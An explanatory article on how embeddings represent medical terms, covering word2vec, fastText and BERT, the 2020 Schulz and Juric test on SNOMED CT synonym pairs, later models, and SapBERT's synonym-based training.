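# How well embeddings represent medical terms, and what their errors mean for clinical AI

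## How software represents a medical term as numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, such as a word, the name of a disease or a page of a patient's record. Developers design embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, which lets software compare meanings with arithmetic. Clinical software relies on this to search records, attach standard codes to what doctors write and check one text against another. How well it does these tasks depends on how accurately the numbers reflect meaning, and medical language makes that accuracy difficult to achieve.

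One disease often has several names. Schumacher and Dredze (2019), in *Learning unsupervised contextual representations for medical synonym discovery*, give the example of "stroke" and "cerebrovascular accident", which share no words but usually mean the same thing, though "stroke" in a note can also be short for heat stroke. Terms with nearly identical spellings can also mean different things. "Dilated RA" and "dilated RV" differ by one letter but refer to different chambers of the heart. A single abbreviation can even have two meanings. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT as a health terminology* gives the example of "IRA", which can stand for either acute renal (kidney) insufficiency or acute respiratory insufficiency.

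### Terms, concepts and the lists that connect them

A term is a string of one or more words, such as "stroke". A concept is one clinical meaning, and synonyms are different terms for the same concept. Experts must judge where one meaning ends and another begins. The US National Library of Medicine's *UMLS Glossary* treats two names as synonymous if the vast majority of experts would see no significant difference between the things they refer to.

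Three collections of such judgements are relevant here. SNOMED CT is an international terminology of more than 350,000 concepts, including diseases, procedures, drugs and body parts. Each concept has a permanent number (22298006 for myocardial infarction, in SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Overview*), one unambiguous full name, and often several synonyms, such as "photosensitivity dermatitis" for "photodermatitis".

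The Unified Medical Language System, or UMLS, links the names that different vocabularies use for the same concept. NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) reports that the May 2026 release holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies. Each concept has roughly five names on average, though some are translations.

ICD-10-CM is the US list of diagnosis codes for hospital billing and statistics. The CDC, the US public health agency, adapts it from the World Health Organization's ICD-10. The latest annual update took effect on October 1, 2026, under CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026).

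Software cannot simply look terms up in these lists, because they are incomplete. Schumacher and Dredze point out that clinicians write in ways that no list anticipates. A list of synonyms also cannot settle what an abbreviation means in a particular note. Embeddings are meant to capture meaning from the text itself.

### Learning a word's numbers from its neighbours

The simplest kind is the word embedding, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever sentence it appears in. The best-known method is word2vec. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the form of it that most later work uses.

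Every word starts with two lists of arbitrary numbers, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is somebody else's neighbour. A program then moves through a large body of text one word at a time. Suppose it has reached "insulin" and "diabetes" stands nearby. The program multiplies the focus list for "insulin" by the neighbour list for "diabetes", number by number, and adds up the products. A high total amounts to a prediction that the two words occur together. They did, so the program adjusts both lists slightly to raise the total. Next it draws a few words at random, perhaps "fracture" and "Tuesday", and adjusts the lists so that their totals with "insulin" fall. In symbols, for a focus list v, the neighbour's list u and the random words' lists u₁ to uₖ, the training raises

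log σ(v · u) + log σ(−v · u₁) + … + log σ(−v · uₖ)

where the dot means "multiply and add up" and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After millions of such steps, the focus lists are the embeddings. GloVe, another common method, gets to a similar result from counts of how often words occur together across a whole collection of text.

For *A Comparison of Word Embeddings for the Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2018), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained word2vec on 15 years of clinical notes from about 113,000 Mayo Clinic patients. They used a window of five words and represented each word with 100 numbers.

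To compare two embeddings, software usually computes their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their length:

cosine similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, the made-up embeddings a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2) each have length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The top of the fraction is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in exactly opposite directions score −1. Scores have no fixed meaning across models, so 0.89 may mark a close match in one model and an ordinary pair in another.

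### Why related terms land close together

Word2vec rests on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from linguistics that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, credit it to Zellig Harris, who published it in 1954. Training only favours numbers that predict a word's neighbours, so any two words with similar neighbours get similar numbers, whether or not their meanings are similar.

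Opposites appear in similar contexts, just as synonyms do. "Hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) both turn up near "blood", "monitor" and "dose", and either one fits the sentence "she has a history of ___". Two drugs of the same class also share contexts. Atorvastatin and simvastatin, which both lower cholesterol, both follow "started on" and come before a number of milligrams. Word2vec tends to place terms that share contexts close together, including pairs like these that a doctor must not confuse.

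The nearest neighbours that Wang and colleagues found for a handful of medical words show this pattern. In the embeddings from clinical notes, the words closest to "diabetes" included "mellitus", the second half of the disease's full name, "dyslipidemia" (abnormal blood fats), a different condition that often accompanies diabetes, and the adjective "uncontrolled". The words close to "opioid" included "opiate", a near-synonym, and "benzodiazepine", a different class of drug. Wang and colleagues count such neighbours as successes because they are clinically relevant, and for some purposes they are successes. They chose the words arbitrarily and judged the results by eye, so the lists illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. A 2020 test on pairs of SNOMED CT terms measured that.

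NLM's glossary makes the same distinction. Frequent co-occurrence can indicate that two concepts are related, but synonyms must share a single meaning.

### Words that are missing from the vocabulary

A word must occur several times in the training text before its numbers become stable, so developers set a minimum. Mikolov and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times, and Wang and colleagues dropped those that occurred fewer than seven times. Dropped words, such as the names of rare syndromes and unusual typing errors, have no embedding, and neither do the names of drugs that came onto the market after training. Common typing errors do have embeddings, such as "caner" and "thraot" in the Mayo Clinic set. Software has to skip a word that has no embedding or fill its place with zeros, and a list of zeros has no direction, so software can't measure its angle to another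 word's embedding.

FastText, which Bojanowski and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem by cutting each word into overlapping runs of three to six characters, learning a list of numbers for each run, and adding the lists together. *SECNLP* (2019), a survey of clinical embeddings, gives the example of "mango", whose runs of four and five characters include "mang", "ango" and "mango", plus others that carry a mark for the beginning or end of the word.

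A word that never occurred in training still gets an embedding if its pieces did. This mostly helps with rare words. On a test set of rare English words, fastText's similarity scores correlated at 0.47 with human ratings, compared with 0.43 for word2vec, but on common words fastText did no better. The drawback is that spelling now affects the embedding. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" share all the pieces of "tension", which is another reason for their embeddings to be similar.

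Later language models split text more crudely, into subword tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common words and fragments of rarer ones. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A frequent word such as "pain" can be one token, while a rare drug name may break into four or five fragments that mean little on their own.

### Terms of several words

Most medical terms have more than one word, but a word embedding represents only one. The usual solution is to average the embeddings of the words in the term, as Wang and colleagues do. Averaging is a simple form of pooling, which is any rule that turns many lists of numbers into one.

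Averaging the numbers for each word ignores word order, which can change the meaning of a medical phrase. Suppose "fever" is (3, 0), "pain" is (0, 3) and "without" is (3, 3). Then "fever without pain" is the sum (6, 6) divided by three, which is (2, 2). "Pain without fever" has the same three words, so its average is also (2, 2), and the two averages would match whatever numbers the words had. The phrases therefore have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, though one describes a patient with a fever and the other a patient without one.

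Mikolov and colleagues call this "indifference to word order" an inherent limitation of word embeddings. They partly addressed it by finding words that occur together unusually often and treating each such group as a single word with its own embedding, so that the embedding for "Air Canada" no longer has to be built from those for "air" and "Canada". The same method can work for "heart failure", but it doesn't help with "fever without pain", which is an ordinary combination of words and not a fixed expression.

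### Numbers that depend on the sentence

A contextual embedding model computes a word's numbers from the whole input each time, rather than using a fixed list. Dandala, Joopudi and colleagues (2020), in *Extraction of Information Related to Drug Safety Surveillance*, use "cold" to show why this matters in clinical notes. The word can mean a low temperature or an infection, and a word embedding has to represent both with one list of numbers.

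BERT, which Devlin and colleagues at Google released in 2018, illustrates the computation. The software splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. It then adds numbers that encode each token's position, so word order affects the result. The lists pass through 12 layers, or 24 in the larger version. Each layer recalculates every token's list as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the input, with weights that depend on those tokens. The last layer produces one list of 768 numbers per token, or 1,024 in the larger version, and the list for "cold" next to "cough" differs from the list for "cold" next to "weather". To train the model, the researchers picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the model until it could predict the originals from the words on both sides.

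So a contextual model can give "fever without pain" and "pain without fever" different numbers. The numbers may not differ enough, though, and context does not always help. Schumacher and Dredze tried to find synonyms in clinical notes with ELMo, an earlier contextual model that first computes numbers from a word's characters alone and then mixes in the rest of the sentence in two later stages. On their tuning data, the later stages did about as well as word2vec or worse. The character stage ranked the right synonyms higher than either later stage did, so much of what helped seems to have been spelling.

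The model still outputs one list per token, but a term or a sentence needs a single list, so the lists have to be pooled. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) describes two common methods: averaging the lists for all the tokens, or keeping only the last token's list. The second suits models that generate text, because each token's numbers reflect only the input up to that point, and so only the last token's list can reflect all of it.

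Pooling alone gives poor results. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how alike two sentences are, over seven test sets. The mean correlation was 0.61 for averaged GloVe word embeddings, 0.55 for averaged BERT outputs, and only 0.29 for the output at the marker that starts every BERT input. BERT is newer and far larger than GloVe, but it did worse because it had not been trained to put similar sentences close together. After further training on labelled pairs of sentences, the same BERT model reached 0.75.

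### Training on matches and non-matches

Most current embedding models get that further training through contrastive training. Each example has a starting text, a second text that matches it, and one or more that do not. The software computes embeddings for all of them, then adjusts the model so that the starting text's embedding moves closer to its match's and away from the others. In one version that Reimers and Gurevych used, the adjustment stops once the match is closer than the non-match by a set margin. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes today's standard method as a language model, followed by pooling, then contrastive training on a very large number of pairs.

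The finished model's similarity scores therefore depend on which pairs its developers chose as matches. The survey lists typical pairs, including questions with their answers, titles with abstracts, and social media posts with comments. A question and its answer are related but not synonymous, so a general-purpose model trained on such pairs can still mix relatedness with sameness. Developers who want synonyms close together can take their pairs from a terminology instead.

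The non-matches matter as much as the matches. A text picked at random is usually unrelated and teaches the model little, so developers add harder non-matches that resemble the match. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for a family of Alibaba models that represent each text by 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. They trained the models first on about 150 million pairs written by a language model, and then on a smaller set of better quality. They also left out any non-match that scored more than 0.1 above the true match, in case it was an unlabelled match. This rule is sensible for web text, but when two diseases have nearly identical names, it might skip the pair that most needs separating.

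### Searching, coding and comparing

Embeddings make it faster to compare many pieces of text. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences by feeding BERT two sentences at a time takes about 50 million runs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate would take 65 hours on one graphics processor. Computing one embedding per sentence and comparing the embeddings takes about five seconds.

This makes embeddings practical for search. A system computes an embedding for each document in advance, then computes one for the query and returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to it. A search for "stroke" can then find a note that mentions only "cerebrovascular accident", which a keyword search would miss. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then writes an answer from the passages the search returned.

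Coding requires a more exact match than search. The software has to match a term in a note to the right concept in SNOMED CT or the UMLS (a task called entity linking) or to the right ICD-10-CM code. If a search for diabetes returns a page on dyslipidemia, the page may still be of some use to a doctor, but a coding system that makes the same substitution records a disease that the patient may not have.

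The same strictness is needed when comparing clinical texts, for instance to find duplicate notes or to check a summary against its source record. These comparisons often involve whole sentences, and two sentences with the same words can report opposite findings if "without" is in a different place.

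## The 2020 test on SNOMED CT term pairs

Until 2020, researchers mostly judged medical embeddings on short lists of term pairs that experts had rated for similarity. Schulz and Juric (2020), in *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?*, replaced these lists with hundreds of thousands of pairs from SNOMED CT, many of them chosen so that spelling would suggest the wrong answer. They tested 23 sets of embeddings, and on the hardest pairs even the best set did only somewhat better than guessing. The embeddings date from 2013 to 2019, so the scores are outdated, but the strong effect of the choice of wrong answers still matters.

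### The older lists of rated pairs

The older lists hold between 29 and 1,000 pairs each. Nine medical coders and three physicians at the Mayo Clinic rated the 101 pairs in MayoSRS, and eight medical residents at the University of Minnesota rated the 566 pairs in UMNSRS-Similarity. *Improving medical term embeddings using UMLS Metathesaurus*, which describes both panels, could use only 67 of the MayoSRS pairs and 306 of the UMNSRS-Similarity pairs, because its embeddings lacked terms in the others.

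The Minnesota ratings run from 0 to 1,600. *Projection Word Embedding Model With Hybrid Sampling Training for Classifying ICD-10-CM Codes* gives as examples a score of 391 for "cataracts" and "insulin" and 1,142 for "obesity" and "diabetes". Obesity and diabetes are related but not synonymous, so an embedding's scores can match ratings like these well without distinguishing related terms from synonyms.

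To test an embedding on such a list, researchers compute the similarity of each pair and check whether the pairs fall in the same order as in the experts' ratings. They measure this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. Schulz and Juric tested their 23 sets on UMNSRS-Similarity, where the best medical word embeddings reached 0.66. GloVe and fastText embeddings trained on ordinary web text reached 0.55 and 0.59, which would suggest that medical training text adds little. On Bio-SimLex, a list of 988 pairs of biomedical words, general fastText embeddings scored 0.77, while the best medical set scored 0.72.

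Most of these lists are too short to settle such questions. On the two shortest, with 29 and 36 pairs, a difference of 0.2 between two embeddings could be statistically insignificant. One set of word2vec embeddings, trained on biomedical articles and Wikipedia, had the highest score on the 29 pairs, 0.85, but scored only 0.54 on UMNSRS-Similarity, significantly lower than eight others.

The lists also contain few multi-word terms of the kind that doctors write. In six of the nine lists that Schulz and Juric examined, at most 2% of the terms have more than one word.

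### Building pairs from a terminology

SNOMED CT records which terms mean the same thing, so Schulz and Juric could collect matching pairs automatically from its January 2019 release. In one dataset, they paired each concept's full name with each of its synonyms. In a second, larger one, they also paired each concept's synonyms with each other.

Three smaller datasets come from concepts that SNOMED CT has retired. Each retired concept links to an active one, and the link gives the reason for the retirement: the old concept was a duplicate, it was wrong or obsolete, or it was ambiguous and the active concept is one of its possible meanings. Only a duplicate link implies that the two names mean exactly the same thing.

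SNOMED CT has no list of terms that differ in meaning, so Schulz and Juric had to create the non-matching pairs. They paired a term either with another picked at random or with the most similarly spelled term that SNOMED CT does not list as similar. They measured similarity in spelling by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. "Hypertension" is two edits from "hypotension", for example, so the second method tends to produce the kind of pair that a clinical system must distinguish.

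Each dataset has as many non-matching pairs as matching ones. The largest has 726,158 pairs in total. Across the datasets, 92% of the terms have more than one word.

Schulz and Juric also split the matching pairs into easy and hard ones, using an edit distance of 5 as the threshold. "Sacrum sprain" and "sacral sprain" are an easy pair with a distance of 2, because replacing "u" with "a" and "m" with "l" turns the first term into the second.

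SNOMED CT lists "sprain of ankle" and "ankle sprain" as names for one concept, but their edit distance is 13, which makes them a hard pair. Edit distance has no operation for moving a word, so reordering words adds almost as much distance as rewriting them. Averaging word embeddings gives the two names similar vectors, because averaging ignores word order and the names differ only by "of".

Schulz and Juric use "malaria" and "paludism" as their example of completely different spellings, but the distance between the two words is exactly 5, which is right at the threshold, because both are short. Four letters change ("m" to "p", the second "a" to "u", "r" to "d" and the last "a" to "s"), and an "m" is added at the end. The hard sets therefore contain long terms with the same words in a different order as well as pairs that require medical knowledge.

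About 83% of the pairs of full names and synonyms are hard. Spelling is misleading in these sets because matching terms are 19.6 edits apart on average, while the closest-spelled non-matches are only 7.9 apart. Spelling is a good guide in the easy sets, where matches average 2.1 edits and non-matches 8.4.

### How three doctors judged the labels

Automatic labels can be wrong, so three doctors checked a sample. The five datasets each had an easy and a hard half and two kinds of non-matches, which made 20 combinations. Schulz and Juric randomly drew 30 matching and 30 non-matching pairs from each combination, 1,200 in total. The doctors decided, without seeing the labels, whether the two terms in each pair could replace each other in consultation notes. They could look terms up or answer "don't know".

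The doctors agreed well with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.85 overall and between 0.65 and 0.95 for individual combinations. Schulz and Juric then compared the labels with the doctors' majority view, leaving out the 3% to 37% of pairs in each sample that had no majority. The two matched for 86% to 100% of the remaining pairs.

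The labels are most reliable for full names with synonyms and for duplicates, where they matched the doctors' view at least 95% of the time. They are least reliable for hard pairs in which one concept replaced another, where the doctors rejected about 30% of the supposed matches. One of the pairs they rejected across the datasets was "abortion in first trimester" and "induced termination of pregnancy", which are related but not the same. A perfect embedding would get a lower score because of such pairs.

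The doctors had no more trouble with non-matching terms that had the closest spelling than with random ones. On the hard pairs of full names and synonyms, with non-matches chosen for the closest spelling, the doctors' majority answer agreed with the labels 98% of the time.

### Comparing terms of several words

Of the 23 sets, 17 were word embeddings and six were contextual models. Schulz and Juric tried several ways to use word embeddings to compare multi-word terms such as "ankle sprain", including the cosine similarity of each term's average word vector. Fuzzy Jaccard similarity worked best on the new pairs for nearly all the word embeddings. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues, also at Babylon Health, had introduced this method in *Don't Settle for Average, Go for the Max* (2019).

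The ordinary Jaccard index compares two sets by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. It gives 0 for "he has a cat" and "she had one dog" because the sentences share no words, although both are about owning a pet. Zhelezniak and colleagues let every word in the vocabulary belong to every text to some degree, based on the similarities between word embeddings. A text that contains "cat" might also contain "pet" to a degree of 0.9 and "airplane" to a degree of 0.05.

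For a term of several words, each vocabulary word gets the highest degree that any word in the term gives it. Two terms A and B, with degrees aᵢ and bᵢ for vocabulary word i, then have the similarity

fuzzy Jaccard(A, B) = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "ankle", "foot", "sprain" and "lung". The similarity is 0.8 between "ankle" and "foot", 0.4 between "ankle" and "sprain", 0.3 between "foot" and "sprain", and 0.1 between "lung" and each of the others. "Ankle sprain" then has the degrees (1, 0.8, 1, 0.1), and "foot sprain" has (0.8, 1, 1, 0.1). The smaller values for each word add up to 2.7 and the larger ones to 3.1, so the similarity between the two terms is 2.7/3.1, or about 0.87.

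Taking the highest degree keeps a distinctive word from being averaged out. Word order still has no effect, however, and the two different injuries in the example still get a high score because the embeddings of "ankle" and "foot" are already close.

The contextual models produce one list of numbers for a whole term. Schulz and Juric compared these lists using Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two lists match in the order of their numbers.

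### Near 80% on easy pairs, near chance on hard ones

Schulz and Juric counted a pair as a match if its similarity score was above a cut-off. For each embedding, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the same test pairs, so the results are best cases. They also dropped every pair containing a word missing from at least one embedding, which left between 49% and 72% of the pairs in the tests that used the most similarly spelled terms as non-matches.

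The table shows the results for full names and synonyms. The first two columns of figures and the last one use closest-spelled non-matches.

| Embeddings | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Hard pairs, random non-matches | AUC, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, PubMed abstracts and MeSH thesaurus, short window | 78.3% | 58.5% | 96.7% | 0.61 |
| word2vec, PubMed abstracts, 30-word window | 75.1% | 57.4% | 96.4% | 0.59 |
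| GloVe, web text | 72.2% | 51.6% | 94.7% | 0.51 |
| fastText, web text | 66.2% | 53.4% | 82.3% | 0.42 |
| ELMo, PubMed abstracts (ELMoPubMed) | 76.1% | 50.4% | 96.1% | 0.41 |
| BERT | 67.4% | 50.4% | 89.9% | 0.39 |
| GPT (2018) | 65.9% | 50.4% | 92.2% | 0.41 |

On the easy pairs, the best word embeddings scored between 75% and 83%, depending on the dataset. A program that compared only spelling would probably do well on these pairs too, which makes the scores less impressive.

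A set of fastText embeddings performed best on the hard pairs in every dataset. It was trained on PubMed, an index of biomedical abstracts, and MeSH, the thesaurus librarians use to label those abstracts by subject. It scored 55.6% on the largest dataset, 58.5% on full names and synonyms, and 64.2%, its best result, on duplicate concepts. Most of the other embeddings scored between 50% and 60%.

Guessing would score about 50%, but the baseline was slightly higher for some sets of pairs. All six contextual models scored exactly 50.4% on the hard pairs of full names and synonyms, and 52.1% on the hard pairs of the largest dataset. The most likely explanation is that no cut-off worked better than giving every pair the same answer. Each score would then be the share of the more common label after Schulz and Juric dropped pairs with missing words. The winning model's 55.6% on the largest dataset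 is 3.5 points above the 52.1% baseline.

These datasets are so large that even trivial differences between embeddings can be statistically significant, whereas the old lists were too short to reveal real ones. On the hard pairs of the largest dataset, one set of embeddings scored 52.6% and another 52.5%, a statistically significant difference that would not matter in a clinic.

Medical word embeddings got between 91% and 98% of the hard pairs right when the non-matches were random, so they do place synonyms much closer together than unrelated terms. Their low scores came from comparisons where the synonym was spelled differently and the non-match was a different concept with almost the same name.

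Schulz and Juric conclude that explicit knowledge from the thesaurus improved the best embeddings. They call this a promising direction, and later developers followed it by training directly on synonym lists. Their figures only partly support the conclusion. Another fastText set also used MeSH, along with hospital notes, but reached 55.0% on the hard pairs of full names and synonyms, about the same as ordinary word2vec. The word2vec set with a 30-word window reached 57.4% without a thesaurus, while a set from the same makers with a two-word window reached 52.3%, so window size mattered about as much as the thesaurus.

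### Why some models did worse than a coin toss

One of the most informative results appears in the AUC, or area under the curve, but not in the accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair has a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. It is 1 if every matching pair scores higher than every non-matching pair, and 0.5 if the scores carry no information about which pairs match.

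BERT's AUC on the hard pairs of full names and synonyms was 0.39, so if one pair of synonyms and one pair with different meanings were drawn at random, the pair with different meanings would score higher about 61% of the time. For example, a model that relies mainly on spelling would score "hypertension" and "hypotension" as more similar than "malaria" and "paludism", which are synonyms. Across the five hard sets, the contextual models had AUCs between 0.29 and 0.48.

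Over some 200,000 pairs, random error can't produce an AUC that far below 0.5, so the scores tended to rank pairs in the wrong order. Schulz and Juric attribute this to contextual models building a term's embedding from characters or word fragments, which gives similarly spelled terms similar embeddings. General fastText embeddings also use runs of characters, and their AUCs of 0.27 to 0.42 on the hard sets fit this explanation. But the MeSH-trained embeddings that scored best are also fastText, so embeddings built from pieces of words can still perform well.

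### Sorting terms into broad categories

A doctor also knows which terms are of the same general kind. To test whether embeddings capture this, Schulz and Juric took three SNOMED CT categories: diagnostic procedures, therapeutic procedures and organisms. The first two are closer in meaning to each other than to the third. For every combination of one term from each category, they counted an error if the diagnostic procedure's embedding was at least as similar to the organism's as to the therapeutic procedure's. Random scores would give an error rate of about 50%.

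ELMoPubMed did best, with errors in 5.6% of combinations. The error rate was 8.6% for the best word embeddings, 10.9% for BERT, and 13.9% for the MeSH-trained set that had done best on the hard pairs. GPT was last, with 33.2%.

So a model can sort terms into broad categories and still fail to identify which terms mean the same thing. Spelling may have helped with the sorting, since procedure names share endings such as "-ectomy" and "-scopy" while organisms mostly have Latin names. The result also depended on the similarity measure. ELMoPubMed's error rate rose to 13.4% with Kendall's tau, which had worked best for it on synonyms. Schulz and Juric describe this as a small first evaluation, and it covers only three categories.

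### Does the conclusion hold?

Schulz and Juric conclude that the embeddings then available could not adequately represent medical terminology at scale. One objection is that they designed the hard sets to produce failure. They kept the matches whose spellings differ and added the non-matches whose spellings are closest, reversing the usual link between spelling and meaning. A program that used only edit distance and labeled closely spelled pairs as different would probably score well on these sets without any medical knowledge. A low score therefore partly measures how much a model relies on spelling, and it can't be used to estimate how often the model would be wrong on ordinary text.

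Still, the hard pairs make up most of the synonym pairs in SNOMED CT, and doctors judge them easily. Software that assigns codes also has to choose among close competitors. For example, its candidates for "type 1 diabetes" will include "type 2 diabetes". Random non-matches leave such competitors out, so they are no better a guide to practice. None of this shows how well either kind of score predicts performance in a working system.

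The comparison between word embeddings and contextual models is weaker evidence, because the contextual models had only general training. They lacked the further training on labelled pairs that had greatly improved BERT for Reimers and Gurevych, and Schulz and Juric say that BERT usually needs such tuning. Their results show that untuned BERT identifies synonyms poorly, but they don't show how well the same design could do after tuning.

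Schulz and Juric also presented every term by itself, so the contextual models had no surrounding words to draw on.

### Synonyms in real clinical notes

Some of these objections don't apply to an experiment by Schumacher and Dredze, which used terms in their original sentences and did not select the wrong answers by spelling. They worked with hospital notes in which annotators had linked each mention of a disorder to a concept. For each mention, the software ranked all the other mentions by cosine similarity. A ranked mention counted as correct if it was linked to the same concept but worded differently.

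On 599 test mentions, word2vec ranked a correct synonym first 29.2% of the time, and counting shared three-character sequences did so 28.0% of the time. A BERT model trained on clinical notes reached 39.1%, and ELMo reached 43.1%, or 44.7% with the patient's diagnosis codes added. The contextual models, BERT and ELMo, beat word embeddings on this test, although contextual models did worse than word embeddings on the hard SNOMED CT pairs.

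The sentence itself may not have contributed much to these results. ELMo did best at its character stage, and BERT also did better before it had mixed in much context. On the tuning data, BERT's first layer ranked a correct synonym first for 43.9% of mentions, compared with 29.3% for its twelfth and last layer. However, a version of ELMo that did not use the full sentence did worse, so the surrounding words may have helped during training.

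Spelling also explains many of the successes. ELMo's correct first choices had an average spelling similarity of 0.84 to the original mention, where 1 means identical strings, compared with 0.48 for all true synonyms in the test set. For example, it found "mitral regurg" for "mitral regurgitation". But it also found some pairs with little spelling in common, such as "difficulty breathing" and "shortness of breath".

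ELMo's errors on clinical notes support Schulz and Juric's choice of non-matches. Schumacher and Dredze reviewed 400 cases in which ELMo's first choice was wrong. In 52% of these, the two mentions shared a word but the other words distinguished them, as in "left atrium dilated" and "right atrium dilated", or "diabetes mellitus" and "diabetes mellitus type 2". In another 16%, they shared part of a word, as in "bradycardic" (with a slow heartbeat) and "tachycardic" (with a fast one). The hard sets are designed to provoke this kind of confusion, which was also the most common kind of error in ordinary notes, at least for this model and a collection of intensive-care records.

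### Later models on similar pairs

Nobody appears to have published results for a newer model on the 2020 pairs. Testing one is harder because the owners of SNOMED CT do not allow others to publish data derived from it. Schulz and Juric published the code that builds the pairs, but running it on a later release of SNOMED CT produces somewhat different pairs.

Most of the later evidence comes from lists of rated pairs instead. In *Biomedical Concept Relatedness* (2020), Schulz, Levy-Kramer and colleagues built a larger list from concepts that occur together in patient records. It has 3,630 pairs, and 89% of its terms have several words, according to *A Hybrid Approach to Measure Semantic Relatedness in Biomedical Concepts* (2021). Its size and multi-word terms fix two faults of the older lists, but its ratings measure how related two concepts are, so a high score does not show that a model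 can recognise synonyms.

Newer models have improved on these lists. *BioLORD* (2022) reports gains over SapBERT, an earlier model trained on UMLS synonyms, of 12.2 points on MayoSRS and 5.8 on the 2020 list. On the Minnesota lists, it gained 6.9 points for relatedness but only 3.0 for similarity, which the paper attributes to training on every type of relationship in the UMLS. Its successor, *BioLORD-2023* (2023), did better, though the paper notes some trade-off between relatedness and similarity. Training a model on which diseases are related may therefore give it less help in distinguishing them.

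*Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that contextual models have also overtaken word embeddings for finding SNOMED CT concepts. The order that Schulz and Juric found in 2020 therefore no longer describes the field. It is less clear whether newer models also resist misleading spelling. *Language Models sounds the Death Knell of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) tested BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical articles, on health terms with SNOMED CT labels. Terms for the same concept were closer together on average than terms for different concepts. But many individual pairs could still be in the wrong order, and the non-matches were not chosen to be difficult.

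The nearest recent equivalent to the 2020 design is a test outside medicine, described in *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025). To find a way to merge duplicate names of technologies, researchers assembled three sets of pairs: synonyms, distinct concepts and unrelated terms. They tried four embedding models, all trained to compare whole texts, with between 22 million and 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). None separated the sets cleanly. A 110-million-parameter model scored almost every synonym pair above 0.80. The 22-million-parameter model missed more synonyms but was better on average at separating synonyms from distinct concepts. The researchers went back to comparing spellings, partly because of these errors and partly because of the computation the models required.

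## Training on synonym lists and linking terms to codes

The contextual models in the 2020 test had not been trained on medical synonyms. Later that year, a group led from the University of Cambridge trained existing BERT models further on the synonyms in the UMLS. They called the result SapBERT, described it in *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations* (Liu, Shareghi and colleagues, 2020), and presented it at a conference in 2021.

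Researchers judge such models mainly by entity linking, using terms from articles, forum posts and patients' notes. The usual score is how often the model ranks the right concept first. As in the hard SNOMED CT pairs, the model must distinguish the right concept from every similarly named one, but each kind of confusion affects the score only as often as it comes up in real text.

### How SapBERT learns synonyms

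Liu and colleagues started with the English names in the 2020AA release of the UMLS. They lowercased the names, removed duplicates and added the trade names of drugs as synonyms, so "Plaquenil" counts as a name for hydroxychloroquine. This gave 9.7 million names, each labeled with the number of its concept. They then paired names that belong to the same concept. A concept with 11 names yields 55 pairs, but they kept at most 50 per concept so that concepts with many names would not dominate the list. The final list has 11.8 million pairs.

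Training takes 256 pairs of names at a time. The software computes an embedding for each of the 512 names, using BERT's output at the marker that starts every input. It then forms every possible triplet within the batch. Each triplet contains a starting name (the anchor), another name for the same concept (the match), and a name for a different concept (the non-match).

Most triplets are too easy to teach the model anything. "Hydroxychlorochin" already lies near "hydroxychloroquine" because the spellings are so alike, while "Plaquenil" and the abbreviation "HCQ" do not. SapBERT's training therefore uses only hard triplets, in which the non-match is closer to the anchor than the match is, by at least a set margin:

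‖f(a) − f(p)‖ ≥ ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ + λ

Here f(a), f(p) and f(n) are the embeddings of the anchor, the match (p for "positive") and the non-match (n for "negative"). The bars stand for the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and λ is the margin, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.2.

The pairs from these triplets go into the multi-similarity loss, a formula that came from image recognition. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from what its developers want, and training adjusts the model to lower it:

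L = (1/B) Σᵢ [ (1/α) log(1 + Σₙ exp(α(Sᵢₙ − ε))) + (1/β) log(1 + Σₚ exp(−β(Sᵢₚ − ε))) ]

B is the number of names in the batch, and each name i serves in turn as the anchor. Sᵢₙ is the cosine similarity between anchor i and one of its hard non-matches, and Sᵢₚ is its similarity to one of its hard matches. The penalty with α grows when non-matches are similar to the anchor, and the penalty with β grows when matches are dissimilar to it. Both penalties change around a similarity of ε, set at 0.5, and α (2) and β (50) control how abruptly.

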